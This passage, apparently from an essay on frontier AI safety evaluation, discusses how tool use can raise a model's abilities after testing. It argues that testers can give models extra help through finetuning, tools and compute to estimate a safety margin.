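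The hardest objection to answer is that abilities now change a great deal without new pretraining. According to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), improvements increasingly come from systems that combine models with tools and working environments. Better tools can therefore make a model dangerous after it has passed its tests, even though its pretraining loss has not changed. For this reason, OpenAI treats the abilities testers find in a model on any one occasion as a lower bound on what it can do. Most of the solvable models have no quantity that corresponds to tools or prompts.

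The best reply builds on Snell and colleagues' finding that finetuning brings out an ability in weaker models. Testers can give a model more help than its users will have, through finetuning, better tools and more computing time per answer. Suppose this help makes a model perform like one with four times the compute. Testing it then shows roughly what the next model will do without help, which restores a margin even if compute grows fourfold between tests. The developer can estimate the margin by running the same tests on older models, with and without help, and comparing the results with those of their successors. The margin disappears if users find better methods than the testers did, and the tests give little evidence about a new skill that the extra help does not bring out.
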